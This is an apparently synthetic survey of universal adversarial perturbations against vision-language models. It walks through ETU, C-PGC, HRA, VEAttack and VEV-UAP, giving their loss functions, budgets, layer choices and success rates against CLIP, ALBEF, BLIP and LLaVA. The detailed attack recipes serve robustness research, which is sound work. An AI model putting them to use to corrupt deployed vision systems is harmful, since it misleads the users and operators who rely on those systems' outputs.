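# Universal adversarial perturbations that leave the image's content visible to people, and their effect on vision-language models

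## What a universal perturbation is

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern of pixels that changes a model's output on almost any image that carries it. "Adversarial" means that someone optimised the pattern against a neural network; random noise of the same strength has far less effect. An attacker does this optimisation once, on a set of training images, and can then apply the pattern to new images. Researchers first studied such patterns on image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes, and later on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together. The pattern can cover the whole image faintly, form a thin border around it or fill a small patch, and a person can usually still tell what the image shows.

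### How a vision-language model processes an image

A VLM begins with a vision encoder, a neural network that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). How the model then uses these vectors depends on the kind of VLM.

Some VLMs match images with texts but don't generate text. The best known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A vision encoder turns the image into a vector, a text encoder does the same for the text, and the pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training raises this score for the true pairs in a batch and lowers it for the mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the class whose caption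 scores highest. An attack therefore only has to move the image's vector closer to a wrong caption's vector than to the right one's.

The largest of CLIP's standard transformer encoders, ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector, called a visual token, for each square. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 visual tokens, and one of 336 by 336 gives 576. The encoder's layers pass information between the squares, so a change in one corner can alter the tokens for the rest of the picture.

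Other VLMs write answers, such as LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 vision encoder to Vicuna, a language model derived from LLaMA. The encoder turns the image into visual tokens, and a projection (a single matrix in the first LLaVA) converts each token into a vector of the length that Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna takes these vectors and the user's question and writes the answer one word-piece at a time, each conditional on the image, the question and the answer so far. LLaVA-1.5, which *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* builds on, has the same layout but uses 336-pixel images and a two-layer network as the projection.

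Liu and colleagues first trained LLaVA's projection alone, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projection and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. They never changed the vision encoder, so LLaVA contains CLIP's encoder exactly as OpenAI published it. An attacker can therefore get the first stage of LLaVA by downloading CLIP, and everything the language model receives about the picture passes through that stage.

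### One pattern for one image, or for all of them

The older kind of attack computes a new perturbation for each image, and these image-specific perturbations can be very brittle. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised a small square of noise for one position in one photograph. When they shifted the square by a single pixel, the classifier went back to its original answer with high confidence.

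Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the universal kind its name and its definition. Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x. A pattern v is universal if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of the pattern. The second requires the pattern to change the label on at least a fraction 1 − δ of natural images. The algorithm starts from an empty pattern and goes through the training images one by one. When the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result back to the size limit. It stops when the pattern changes enough of the labels.

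They computed patterns from 10,000 images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and allowed each pixel value to move by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 other ImageNet photographs, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. On CaffeNet, another of the six, a universal pattern changed 85% of labels while random noise of the same overall length changed 10%, so strength alone cannot account for the effect. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that the shortest way across the boundary between two labels points in similar directions for many images, so a single well-chosen direction moves most of them across it.

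Later work mostly poses the problem as one of average loss. A loss L is a number that grows as the model's output f(x) gets further from the correct answer y. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, look for the one pattern d that makes the average as large as possible over N images:

maximise over d: (1/N) · Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + d), yᵢ ), subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

The subscript ∞ means that the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately. The image-specific problem is the same except that each image has its own dᵢ inside the sum. An attacker who can choose a separate pattern for each image could choose the same one for all of them, so at equal ε the best universal pattern cannot do more damage than the best image-specific ones. In practice, universal perturbations need a much larger ε. Shafahi and colleagues give 10 as the usual ε for universal perturbations on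 ImageNet, while image-specific ones often do considerable harm at 2.

To solve the problem, they take a small batch of images, compute the direction in d that most increases the batch's average loss, step in that direction, clip every value of d to between −ε and ε, and repeat with the next batch. They also cap the loss of each image, because the usual loss has no upper bound and one badly misclassified image could otherwise dominate the average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier had 95.2% accuracy on clean images. With ε = 8, plain gradient steps reduced this to 42.56%, and three better optimisers reduced it to between 13% and 14%. A weak attack result may therefore reflect weak optimisation, and is little evidence by itself that the model is robust.

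The same objective applies to VLMs with a different L. For CLIP, L can measure how far the image's vector has moved from those of the matching captions. For a model like LLaVA, L can measure how improbable the correct answer is, and the average must then run over questions as well as images for the pattern to work whatever the user asks. The move to VLMs is fairly recent, and according to *LAMP* (2026), work on universal perturbations for vision-language and multimodal language models remains limited.

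### One formula for borders, patches and faint noise

The shapes that a perturbation can take differ less than they appear to. Let x be the image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and let d be a pattern of the same size. Let M be a mask, a grid of the same size that holds 1 where the attacker changes the picture and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can add the pattern to the picture:

x′ = x + M·d, with every value of d between −ε and +ε

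or put the pattern in the picture's place:

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·d, with every value of d between 0 and 1

The dot denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses the additive form with a mask over part of the image, and Karmon and colleagues use the replacing form. In the additive form, the image stays visible through the pattern, and the final pixels still differ from image to image. The replacing form removes the content under the mask for both people and the model, and leaves identical pixels there in every attacked image.

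| Design | Where M is 1 | Form | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-image perturbation | every pixel | additive | ε, the largest change per pixel |
| Border | a band W pixels wide along the edge | replacing | the width W |
| Corner patches | a square in each of the four corners | replacing | the side of the squares |
| Single patch | one small region, often anywhere in the image | replacing | the area of the region |

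The budget of a full-image perturbation limits how much pixel values can change, while the budget of a border or patch limits the share of pixels it can cover. Neither budget can be converted into the other, so calling faint noise "stronger" or weaker than a border means little unless both budgets are given. Borders and patches are easier to compare because both are measured by area. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a border 4 pixels wide covers 7.0% of the area, the same as four corner squares about 30 pixels on a side.

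Some published designs depart slightly from the formula. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, also shrank the picture to make room for the border, in which case x is the smaller picture with an empty margin and the border hides nothing. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave M no fixed position. They trained a patch to make a classifier output a chosen class, averaging over images and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch so that it would work wherever it was placed. They also describe a camouflaged patch, which must stay within ε of some innocuous picture. That limit applies to the patch's appearance and does not depend on the image underneath. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, applied the mask to CLIP-type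 models and gave patches priority over full-image noise, since an attacker can put a patch on a real object but cannot edit the pixels of a physical scene.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, describes two black-box methods. The attacker can send the model many inputs and adjust them based on its outputs, or can train the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and hope that it also works on the target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this transfer between classifiers. Their pattern for VGG-19 changed 77.8% of labels on VGG-19 itself and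 between 53.6% and 73.5% on the five other classifiers. Their pattern for GoogLeNet transferred less well, changing 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet and 39.2% to 46.2% on the others.

The term "black-box" is used for attacks that assume different amounts of knowledge about the target. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker trains without the target model, dataset or task. Someone attacking a product built like LLaVA may have its exact vision encoder but not the language model's weights. Dai and colleagues call this partial knowledge "gray-box" and observe that most attacks on VLMs that contain a large language model go through the encoder or the projection.

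A targeted attack forces an output the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong. The distinction can be less clear for universal patterns, because the untargeted ones of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pushed most images towards a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen. Attackers can also use universal images to defeat a model's safety training, a goal that Dai and colleagues class separately as jailbreaking.

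The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attacker's goal is met, so it depends on how that goal is defined. Karmon and colleagues trained universal noise patches, each covering about 2% of the image, for 14 target classes and placed them in the bottom right corner of 100 unseen photographs. Across the same attempts, the classifier gave the target class with at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of cases, ranked it first in 74.1%, and no longer gave the original class in 78.9%. The fooling ratio of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counts every changed label, including those where the pattern corrects a mistake, so a reader cannot convert it into a loss of accuracy. For image-text matching, Zheng and colleagues set a stricter goal, under which an attack succeeds only if no matching text remains among the top k results for the image.

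### Two senses in which the content may survive

Most of the attacks above are designed to leave an image's content visible to people while making the model's output no longer reflect it. For example, when Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%, though the banana was still in plain view.

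Researchers often assume that an image's content stays visible to people more than they test it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use example pictures to support their claim that their patterns are nearly invisible, and Karmon and colleagues put noise in the corners because it is least likely to cover the main object there. If a patch does cover the object, the model may fail only because the object is hidden, and a plain grey square might have the same effect. An occlusion control checks for this by covering the same pixels with plain colour or random noise.

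## Training one full-image perturbation to break image-text matching

Researchers usually use image-text retrieval to measure attacks on matching models such as CLIP. In caption retrieval, the model ranks a pool of captions by their score with a given photograph. In image retrieval, it ranks a pool of photographs by their score with a given caption. Recall at k, written R@k, is the share of queries with a correct match among the first k results.

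Nearly all the test queries come from two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30K with 31,783 photographs and MSCOCO with 164,000. Each photograph has about five captions. The usual test sets hold 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K and 5,000 from MSCOCO, and the larger pool makes matching harder on MSCOCO. Before any attack, CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder ranks a correct caption first for 82.2% of the Flickr30K test photographs and 52.4% of the MSCOCO ones.

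Attack success rates in this section are for R@1 unless stated otherwise. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful when the model answered a query correctly before the attack and ranks a wrong result first afterwards. Zheng and colleagues instead report recall after the attack. If recall falls from 82.2% to 38.8%, the attack broke at least 52.8% of the queries that the model previously answered correctly. The true share may be higher, because the remaining 38.8% can include queries that the model got wrong before.

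The attacks below also target ALBEF, TCL, X-VLM and BLIP, which were trained on image-text pairs too. Some of these models have an additional encoder that combines the image and text, but the attacks need only the separate image and text encoders, which all of them have.

### Training the whole pattern and its pieces

Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, proposed a method called ETU (Effective and Transferable Universal Adversarial Attack). It extends a simple objective. Write f(x) for the image encoder's vector for image x, and g(t) for the text encoder's vector for caption t. The attacker looks for a pattern d that pushes each perturbed image away from its own clean version and from its caption:

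maximise over d: L₁ = Σᵢ [ ℓ( f(xᵢ + d), f(xᵢ) ) + ℓ( f(xᵢ + d), g(tᵢ) ) ], subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ℓ measures how different two vectors are. Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The attack is untargeted because L₁ doesn't favour any particular wrong caption.

A pattern that maximises L₁ alone tends to overfit the surrogate and loses much of its effect on other models. ETU therefore adds two more terms. The first, L₂, is L₁ computed with a random crop of the pattern, enlarged to full size, in place of the whole pattern. This makes each region harmful by itself, so the pattern relies less on surrogate-specific interactions between regions.

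The second extra term, L₃, also uses enlarged pieces of the pattern but adds them to altered photographs. An operation called ScMix crops two random regions of a photograph, enlarges both and blends them. It then mixes in another photograph, giving the blend a weight of 0.8 and the other photograph 0.2. The result mostly shows the original subject, so the original caption still fits.

The full objective is L₁ + L₂ + L₃. Zhang and colleagues maximise it with clipped gradient steps, running 100 iterations with batches of 16 images and ε = 12 on the 0–255 scale.

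They trained and tested on the same Flickr30K test photographs, so their MSCOCO results, not their Flickr30K results, show that the pattern works on new images. The table gives success rates for caption retrieval on MSCOCO, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

| Target model | L₁ alone (%) | ETU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (surrogate) | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 59.1 | 72.0 |
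| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.3 | 45.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| ALBEF | 25.9 | 32.4 |
| TCL | 27.3 | 34.0 |

Even with the simple objective, a single pattern trained on Flickr30K makes over 90% of queries about unseen photographs fail on the surrogate. ETU's extra terms lower the success rate slightly on the surrogate but raise it by up to 13 points on other models. More varied training images do not always help transfer. When Zhang and colleagues used ScMix to train the whole pattern and left out the cropped pieces, success rose to 96.8% on the surrogate but fell to 24.7% on ALBEF, below the simple objective's rate there.

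The lower figures in the table need some caution. A success at R@1 only requires one wrong caption to outrank the correct ones, and the MSCOCO pool has many wrong captions that almost fit the image. Random noise of the same strength would probably change some of the top-ranked captions too, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. Under the stricter R@10 measure, which requires that no correct caption remain in the top ten, the success rate on ALBEF falls from 32.4% to 11.3%.

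### Pushing images across the boundaries between captions

Zheng and colleagues start from geometry. They treat each caption as a class, with the caption's vector in the role of the weights of a linear classifier. The score of caption j for image x is sⱼ(x) = f(x)·g(tⱼ). Suppose that y is the matching caption and l is a wrong one. The boundary between them is the set of images for which the two scores are equal, and the shortest step to it is approximately

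r = [ s_y(x) − s_l(x) ] · ( ∇s_l(x) − ∇s_y(x) ) / ‖∇s_l(x) − ∇s_y(x)‖²

The difference between the gradients gives the direction in pixel space that most quickly raises the wrong caption's score relative to the right one's. The remaining factors set the length of the step. The formula is only approximate because the encoder isn't linear, so the algorithm repeats the step, going 2% further than the calculated distance, until the wrong caption scores higher than the right one.

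Pushing an image across one boundary places one wrong caption above the right one, which affects R@1 but not R@10. Zheng and colleagues measure both, so their algorithm pushes each image across ten boundaries at once. It uses the ten highest-scoring wrong captions, because finding the ten nearest boundaries exactly would take a separate gradient computation for every caption in the pool. It then adds the step to the shared pattern, clips the pattern to the budget and moves on to the next image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same image-by-image method for classifiers, with labels instead of captions.

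For image retrieval, the algorithm keeps the caption's vector fixed and changes the photographs until ten wrong ones score higher than the right one for that caption. The results depend on which retrieval direction the attack trains against. In the patch version of the attack on CLIP ViT-B/16, training only against caption retrieval left 1.6% of caption queries and 25.9% of image queries correct at R@1. Training only against image retrieval left almost no queries of either kind correct.

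A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the pattern moved every image's vector by the same amount u. Ignoring the rescaling of vectors to unit length, the score between photograph i and caption t would change from vᵢ·t to vᵢ·t + u·t. For a given caption, every photograph's score changes by the same u·t, so the ranking of photographs stays the same. For a given photograph, the captions' scores change by different amounts, and captions that point in the direction of u move to the top of the ranking. A universal pattern can therefore ruin caption retrieval by adding the same vector to every image's vector, but to ruin image retrieval it must also make the images' vectors harder to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues similarly explain that the photographs all move away from their captions together and mostly keep their order.

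The full-image perturbation was trained only against image retrieval, on 1,000 Flickr30K photographs and their 5,000 captions, with ε = 10. Each cell shows R@1 in per cent before and after the attack, where the same encoder is both surrogate and target.

| CLIP encoder | Captions, Flickr30K | Images, Flickr30K | Captions, MSCOCO | Images, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82.2 → 38.8 | 62.1 → 9.4 | 52.4 → 15.8 | 33.1 → 6.7 |
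| ViT-B/32 | 78.6 → 41.0 | 58.8 → 13.2 | 50.2 → 17.7 | 30.5 → 7.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.3 → 42.4 | 64.8 → 8.2 | 56.3 → 16.3 | 36.5 → 4.4 |

On Flickr30K, the pattern causes at least 48% to 53% of the caption queries that the model had answered correctly to fail, and at least 78% to 87% of the image queries. The loss on MSCOCO is as large or larger for captions, though the pattern was made using only Flickr30K. ETU is stronger on the same ViT-B/16 encoder, reaching 88.5% and 92.7% on Flickr30K, but the comparison favours it because it had a larger ε and trained on the test photographs.

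Zheng and colleagues also tried limiting the overall length of the pattern, to 2,000 on the 0–255 scale. For a 224-pixel colour image, this allows an average change of about 5 per value, though single values can move by more than 10. This limit usually did more damage than the per-pixel one. On ViT-B/32, caption recall fell to 13.7%, compared with 41.0% under the per-pixel limit. On ViT-L/14, it did less damage to image retrieval, where 14.1% of queries still succeeded, compared with 8.2%.

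Their test on BEiT3, a larger model that takes 384-pixel images, gives better evidence of what the pattern depends on. Using a copy of BEiT3 tuned for MSCOCO, they trained one pattern on 1,000 MSCOCO photographs and another on 1,000 Flickr30K photographs, with the same length limit of 2,000. On MSCOCO, the MSCOCO-trained pattern cut caption recall from 79.0% to 17.7%, and the Flickr30K-trained pattern cut it to 18.9%. The two patterns did almost equal damage, which suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder and that the training photographs help locate it.

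### Reversing the pairs that the model learned from

ETU and the method of Zheng and colleagues adjust the pattern's pixels directly. Fang and colleagues instead train a second neural network, a generator, to produce the pattern. Their method, C-PGC (Contrastive-training Perturbation Generator with Cross-modal conditions), appeared at the ICCV 2025 conference.

The generator turns a fixed 3 by 3 grid of random numbers into a pattern the size of the image. Extra layers also feed it the text vectors of the current training image's captions. When training ends, the algorithm returns the generator's most recent output as the universal pattern.

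The loss turns CLIP's own kind of training, known as contrastive learning, against it by swapping the roles of true and mismatched pairs. For each perturbed image, let P be the sum of exp(cos/τ) over its true captions, where cos is the pair's cosine score and τ = 0.1. Let F be the same sum over captions that don't fit the image. The generator minimises

L = log( P / (P + F) ) − λ·D, with λ = 0.1

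where D is the distance between the vectors of the perturbed and clean versions of the image. The first term falls when the true captions lose score and the wrong captions gain it. The L₁ objective of ETU only pushes the image away from where it belongs, while this one also gives it a place to go.

The attack's success depends heavily on which wrong captions it pulls each image towards. For each image, C-PGC draws a random batch of caption sets and uses the set whose vectors are furthest from the image's. Fang and colleagues tested this choice on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate model. Full C-PGC had a caption success rate of 90.1% on ALBEF and 62.1% on TCL. With randomly chosen wrong captions, the rates fell to 61.9% and 43.7%. Removing the contrastive term altogether lowered the rate less on ALBEF, to 76.5%, but more on TCL, to 35.0%.

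A plausible reason is that a single pattern can only pull all images towards the same few places. If the target captions change at random, the pulls for different images conflict. The furthest captions may conflict less, but Fang and colleagues don't measure this.

They trained the generator with ε = 12 for 40 passes over 30,000 photographs from the training sets, separate from the test photographs. The attack lost most of its strength at ε = 4, which they attribute to the pattern being too faint to work on varied images. Raising ε from 12 to 16 made the attack only slightly stronger.

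A pattern can work on photographs from a dataset it was not trained on, which may help explain why one pattern is enough. With ALBEF as surrogate, a pattern trained on MSCOCO had a caption success rate of 88.1% on Flickr30K, close to the 90.1% of the pattern trained on Flickr30K itself. Training on MSCOCO instead of Flickr30K lowered the rate from 93.3% to 80.0% with X-VLM as surrogate and raised it from 88.9% to 94.0% with CLIP's transformer encoder.

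Fang and colleagues measured the average distance between the vectors of matching images and captions before and after the attack. When the perturbation was trained and tested on ALBEF, the distance grew by 8.83, apparently a percentage, since their measure also takes values such as −1.71, which would be impossible for a plain ratio. The attack makes nine in ten caption queries fail on the same model. Retrieval depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift of under a tenth can be enough if the wrong captions were close behind the right ones.

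### C-PGC and ETU on the same benchmark

Fang and colleagues ran both attacks on Flickr30K at ε = 12. The table gives success rates for a pattern trained on ALBEF, with caption retrieval before the slash and image retrieval after it.

| Target model | ETU (%) | C-PGC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (surrogate) | 78.0 / 84.6 | 90.1 / 88.8 |
| TCL | 29.9 / 35.9 | 62.1 / 64.5 |
| X-VLM | 14.3 / 22.0 | 20.5 / 39.4 |
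| CLIP, transformer encoder | 23.8 / 39.2 | 43.1 / 65.9 |
| CLIP, convolutional encoder | 33.6 / 47.7 | 54.4 / 72.5 |
| BLIP | 22.6 / 32.3 | 44.8 / 56.4 |

C-PGC's gain over ETU on the surrogate itself is modest. For captions, it ranges from 0.1 points with X-VLM to 12.3 with BLIP, and is 12.1 with ALBEF. On unseen models, C-PGC leads by an average of 17.8 points across all the surrogates on Flickr30K. The gap can be much wider on MSCOCO, where the caption success rate is 82.5% against 27.4% when a perturbation trained on ALBEF is applied to TCL. ETU is slightly ahead in a few cases, such as transfer between the two CLIP encoders on MSCOCO (82.1% against 81.6% for captions).

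This comparison is uneven because C-PGC changes both the image and the text, while ETU changes only the image. A second generator, trained in the same way, produces one universal word. The attack uses it to replace the word in the caption that most influences the text vector. In two of the captions that Fang and colleagues show, the universal word is "luckily".

The word swap is a realistic advantage only if the attacker can edit the text. Zheng and colleagues leave text out because an attacker normally can't edit what a user types, and because replacing words damages the meaning. Fang and colleagues defend the swap with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Their altered captions score between 0.87 and 0.89 against the originals, higher than those of two earlier image-specific attacks. But a caption can score high overall even after losing the one word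 that identified the picture, which is the word the attack replaces.

Fang and colleagues report no success rates for the image pattern alone, so their results don't show that the reversed pairs account for the size of C-PGC's lead over ETU. Their ablations also don't include training the pixels directly with the same loss, so the generator's contribution is unclear.

### Using past and future gradients, and separating the image from the word

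A more recent method, HRA (Hierarchical Refinement Attack), helps to separate the two effects. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* keeps the L₁ objective and the ScMix images of ETU and changes the update. Step-by-step optimisation can settle on a pattern that suits the surrogate and little else. HRA tries to avoid this by combining three gradients:

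g̃ = g + 0.9·g_past + 0.1·g_future

Here g is the gradient for the current batch and g_past carries over the previous direction. To estimate g_future, the algorithm takes a few trial steps ahead on the same batch and averages the gradients at those steps. Two trial steps gave the best balance. Training then took 553 seconds on one L40S graphics card, compared with 229 seconds without looking ahead.

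For the text, HRA picks a universal word from the training captions. To find a few influential words per caption, it masks each word in turn and measures how far the text vector moves. It then puts these candidates into other captions and keeps the word that does the most damage overall. At test time, this word replaces either a random word or the most important one.

The ablations give separate results for the image pattern and the word. The table shows success rates on Flickr30K at ε = 12 with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, for the variant that replaces the most important word. As before, caption retrieval comes before the slash and image retrieval after it.

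| Target model | ETU, image only (%) | HRA, image only (%) | HRA, word only (%) | HRA, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (surrogate) | 88.5 / 92.7 | 80.5 / 89.3 | 36.3 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 95.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 56.8 / 61.3 | 67.4 / 76.4 | 40.5 / 74.4 | 76.6 / 88.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.9 / 28.5 | 36.8 / 66.3 | 32.0 / 61.6 | 61.8 / 85.7 |
| ALBEF | 13.1 / 17.3 | 20.3 / 21.2 | 22.7 / 58.0 | 41.0 / 70.3 |
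| TCL | 18.6 / 21.6 | 24.3 / 24.4 | 35.3 / 69.1 | 52.4 / 77.0 |

Without the word swap, HRA's image pattern is weaker than ETU's on the surrogate but stronger on every unseen model in the table, though only by about 3 to 7 points on ALBEF and TCL. On these two models, most of the success in image retrieval comes from the word swap. This is unsurprising, because the caption is the query and the attack has removed its most informative word. A person given the altered caption might also choose the wrong photograph. The ablations don't include a control with an arbitrary replacement word, so they don't show how much of the effect is adversarial.

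Looking ahead also seems to matter less than looking back. The table below shows caption success rates for the combined image and word attack, again with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate.

| Target model | No past or future gradients (%) | Ordinary momentum, past only (%) | Past and future (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.3 | 59.8 | 61.8 |
| ALBEF | 34.1 | 36.1 | 41.0 |

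On ViT-L/14, where the total gain is largest, ordinary momentum accounts for nearly all of it.

The paper is inconsistent in places. The update equation adds the future gradient, as above, but the pseudocode subtracts it. The main results give HRA a caption success rate of 90.6% on its surrogate, while the ablation gives 99.1% for what should be the same run. The ablation also lists 35.7% on the surrogate for ordinary momentum, which is about what the word achieves alone and far below the same pattern's 71.9% on ResNet-50. The surrogate figures are therefore less reliable than the transfer figures, which agree to within about a point between the main results and the ablation.

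Image captioning also tests the image pattern alone, because the model receives no text that an attacker could edit. The HRA experiments used patterns trained on Flickr30K to attack BLIP as it captioned MSCOCO photographs. Without an attack, BLIP scored 131.4 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, ETU reduced the score to 114.8, C-PGC to 117.3 and HRA to 106.6. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the scores were 109.3, 112.7 and 108.2. C-PGC was much stronger than ETU in retrieval but slightly weaker in captioning, and HRA was only slightly stronger than ETU with ALBEF.

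The contrast with visual grounding, where the model must find the region of a picture that a phrase describes, supports the same conclusion. The word swap can be applied to the phrase, and C-PGC lowers accuracy far more than ETU does. With CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, ALBEF's accuracy on the validation set fell from 51.2% to 48.5% under ETU, 41.6% under C-PGC and 32.9% under HRA.

Fang and colleagues report that a C-PGC pattern trained on ALBEF reduced BLIP's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 92.5, a much stronger result than the 112.7 in the HRA experiments. The training photographs may explain part of the difference. The HRA experiments trained the pattern on Flickr30K and tested it on MSCOCO with a different model, whereas Fang and colleagues may have both trained and tested on MSCOCO. If so, C-PGC's image pattern depends more on the training photographs when it is used against an unseen model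 than its results on the surrogate suggest.

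## How damage to the vision encoder reaches the language model

LLaVA's language model receives an image only as visual tokens from CLIP's encoder, so an attacker who corrupts those tokens can ruin the model's answers without access to the language model.

The attacks on matching models in the previous section targeted a different output of the same encoder, the vector that CLIP compares with captions. CLIP computes this vector from the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no particular square of the image. LLaVA discards the class token, so a pattern that ruins retrieval may do much less harm to its answers.

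### From the visual tokens to the language model's input

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, worked out what the projection does to a change in the visual tokens. Let Z be a matrix with one row per visual token, ΔZ the change that a perturbation causes, and W the projection matrix of the first LLaVA. The language model's input then changes by ΔZ·W, and

‖ΔZ·W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖

The bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The smallest singular value, σ_min(W), is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction. W turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it can preserve every direction, and Mei and colleagues measured σ_min(W) at about 0.6 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. As long as σ_min(W) is above zero, the projection cannot reduce a change in the tokens to zero.

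The guarantee holds only for a single matrix, whereas LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network. It also covers only the size of the change in the tokens. Random noise changes the tokens too, so only experiments can show whether a change of a given size makes the answers wrong.

Mei and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image, taking 100 gradient steps to make the perturbed visual tokens point in a different direction from the clean ones. The attack uses no question, no label and no part of the language model. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results for different targets of the attack, with CIDEr scores for captions and accuracy in per cent for VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

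| Target of the attack | COCO captions, ε = 2 | COCO captions, ε = 4 | VQAv2, ε = 2 | VQAv2, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Class token only | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Class token and visual tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Visual tokens only | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

Including the class token made the attack weaker, presumably because part of the budget went into changing a vector that LLaVA never reads. To explain the gap theoretically, Mei and colleagues estimate that an attack on the class token moves the visual tokens by at most about 3/√n as much, where n is the number of visual tokens, or under a fifth for 256 tokens. The table is better evidence than this estimate, which assumes that each token draws almost equally on all the others and follows the change through only one layer. The estimate also takes one factor to be close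 to 1, but they measured it at 1.23, which would raise the 3 to about 4.

Attacking the language model as well as the vision encoder added almost nothing. When Mei and colleagues also pushed the language model's internal vectors away from their clean values, the caption score at ε = 4 went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30K, while the running time almost quadrupled.

An attack on the encoder also transfers between tasks. At ε = 4, a white-box attack trained on COCO captions left VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9%, and one trained on VQAv2 left the caption score at 58.5. The encoder attack left VQAv2 accuracy at 38.4% and the caption score at 7.1, using the same perturbed images for both tasks. The white-box attack trained on VQAv2 was stronger on that task, cutting accuracy to 25.3%.

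Question answering suffers less than captioning throughout these results. Mei and colleagues point out that LLaVA's output attends more to the question and slightly less to the image (0.08 against 0.10 on average) when the model answers questions than when it writes captions. Another likely reason is that a model can guess many VQAv2 answers from the wording of the question alone.

### Attacking the value vectors in the middle layers

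VEV-UAP, a universal perturbation aimed at what its developers call the vulnerable components of the vision encoder, uses one pattern for all images. Its target is a specific part of the attention mechanism. In each layer, the encoder computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then builds the new content of token i from the values of all the tokens:

new content of i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

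The attention weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. Queries and keys therefore determine where information travels, and values are the information itself. If a perturbation disturbs only the weights, a token still receives a mixture of correct values, but if it disturbs the values, the token receives wrong information whatever the weights are.

VEV-UAP looks for the pattern d that turns the value vectors as far as possible from their clean directions:

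maximise over d: the average over images x and layers l of [ 1 − cos( V_l(x), V_l(x + d) ) ], subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ 16

V_l(x) stands for the value vectors in layer l. The developers chose which layers to attack by measuring how much an attack on each group of layers changed the language model's internal vectors. Attacks on the middle-to-late layers changed them most, and the final attack uses layers 14 to 17 of CLIP's encoder, layers 14 to 28 of EVA-CLIP (the encoder in InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4), and layers 12 to 21 of the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL.

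Training used 200,000 ImageNet photographs, with no text and no language model. It took 3.2 hours for the CLIP encoder, compared with 20.4 hours for universal versions of attacks that compute gradients through the whole VLM.

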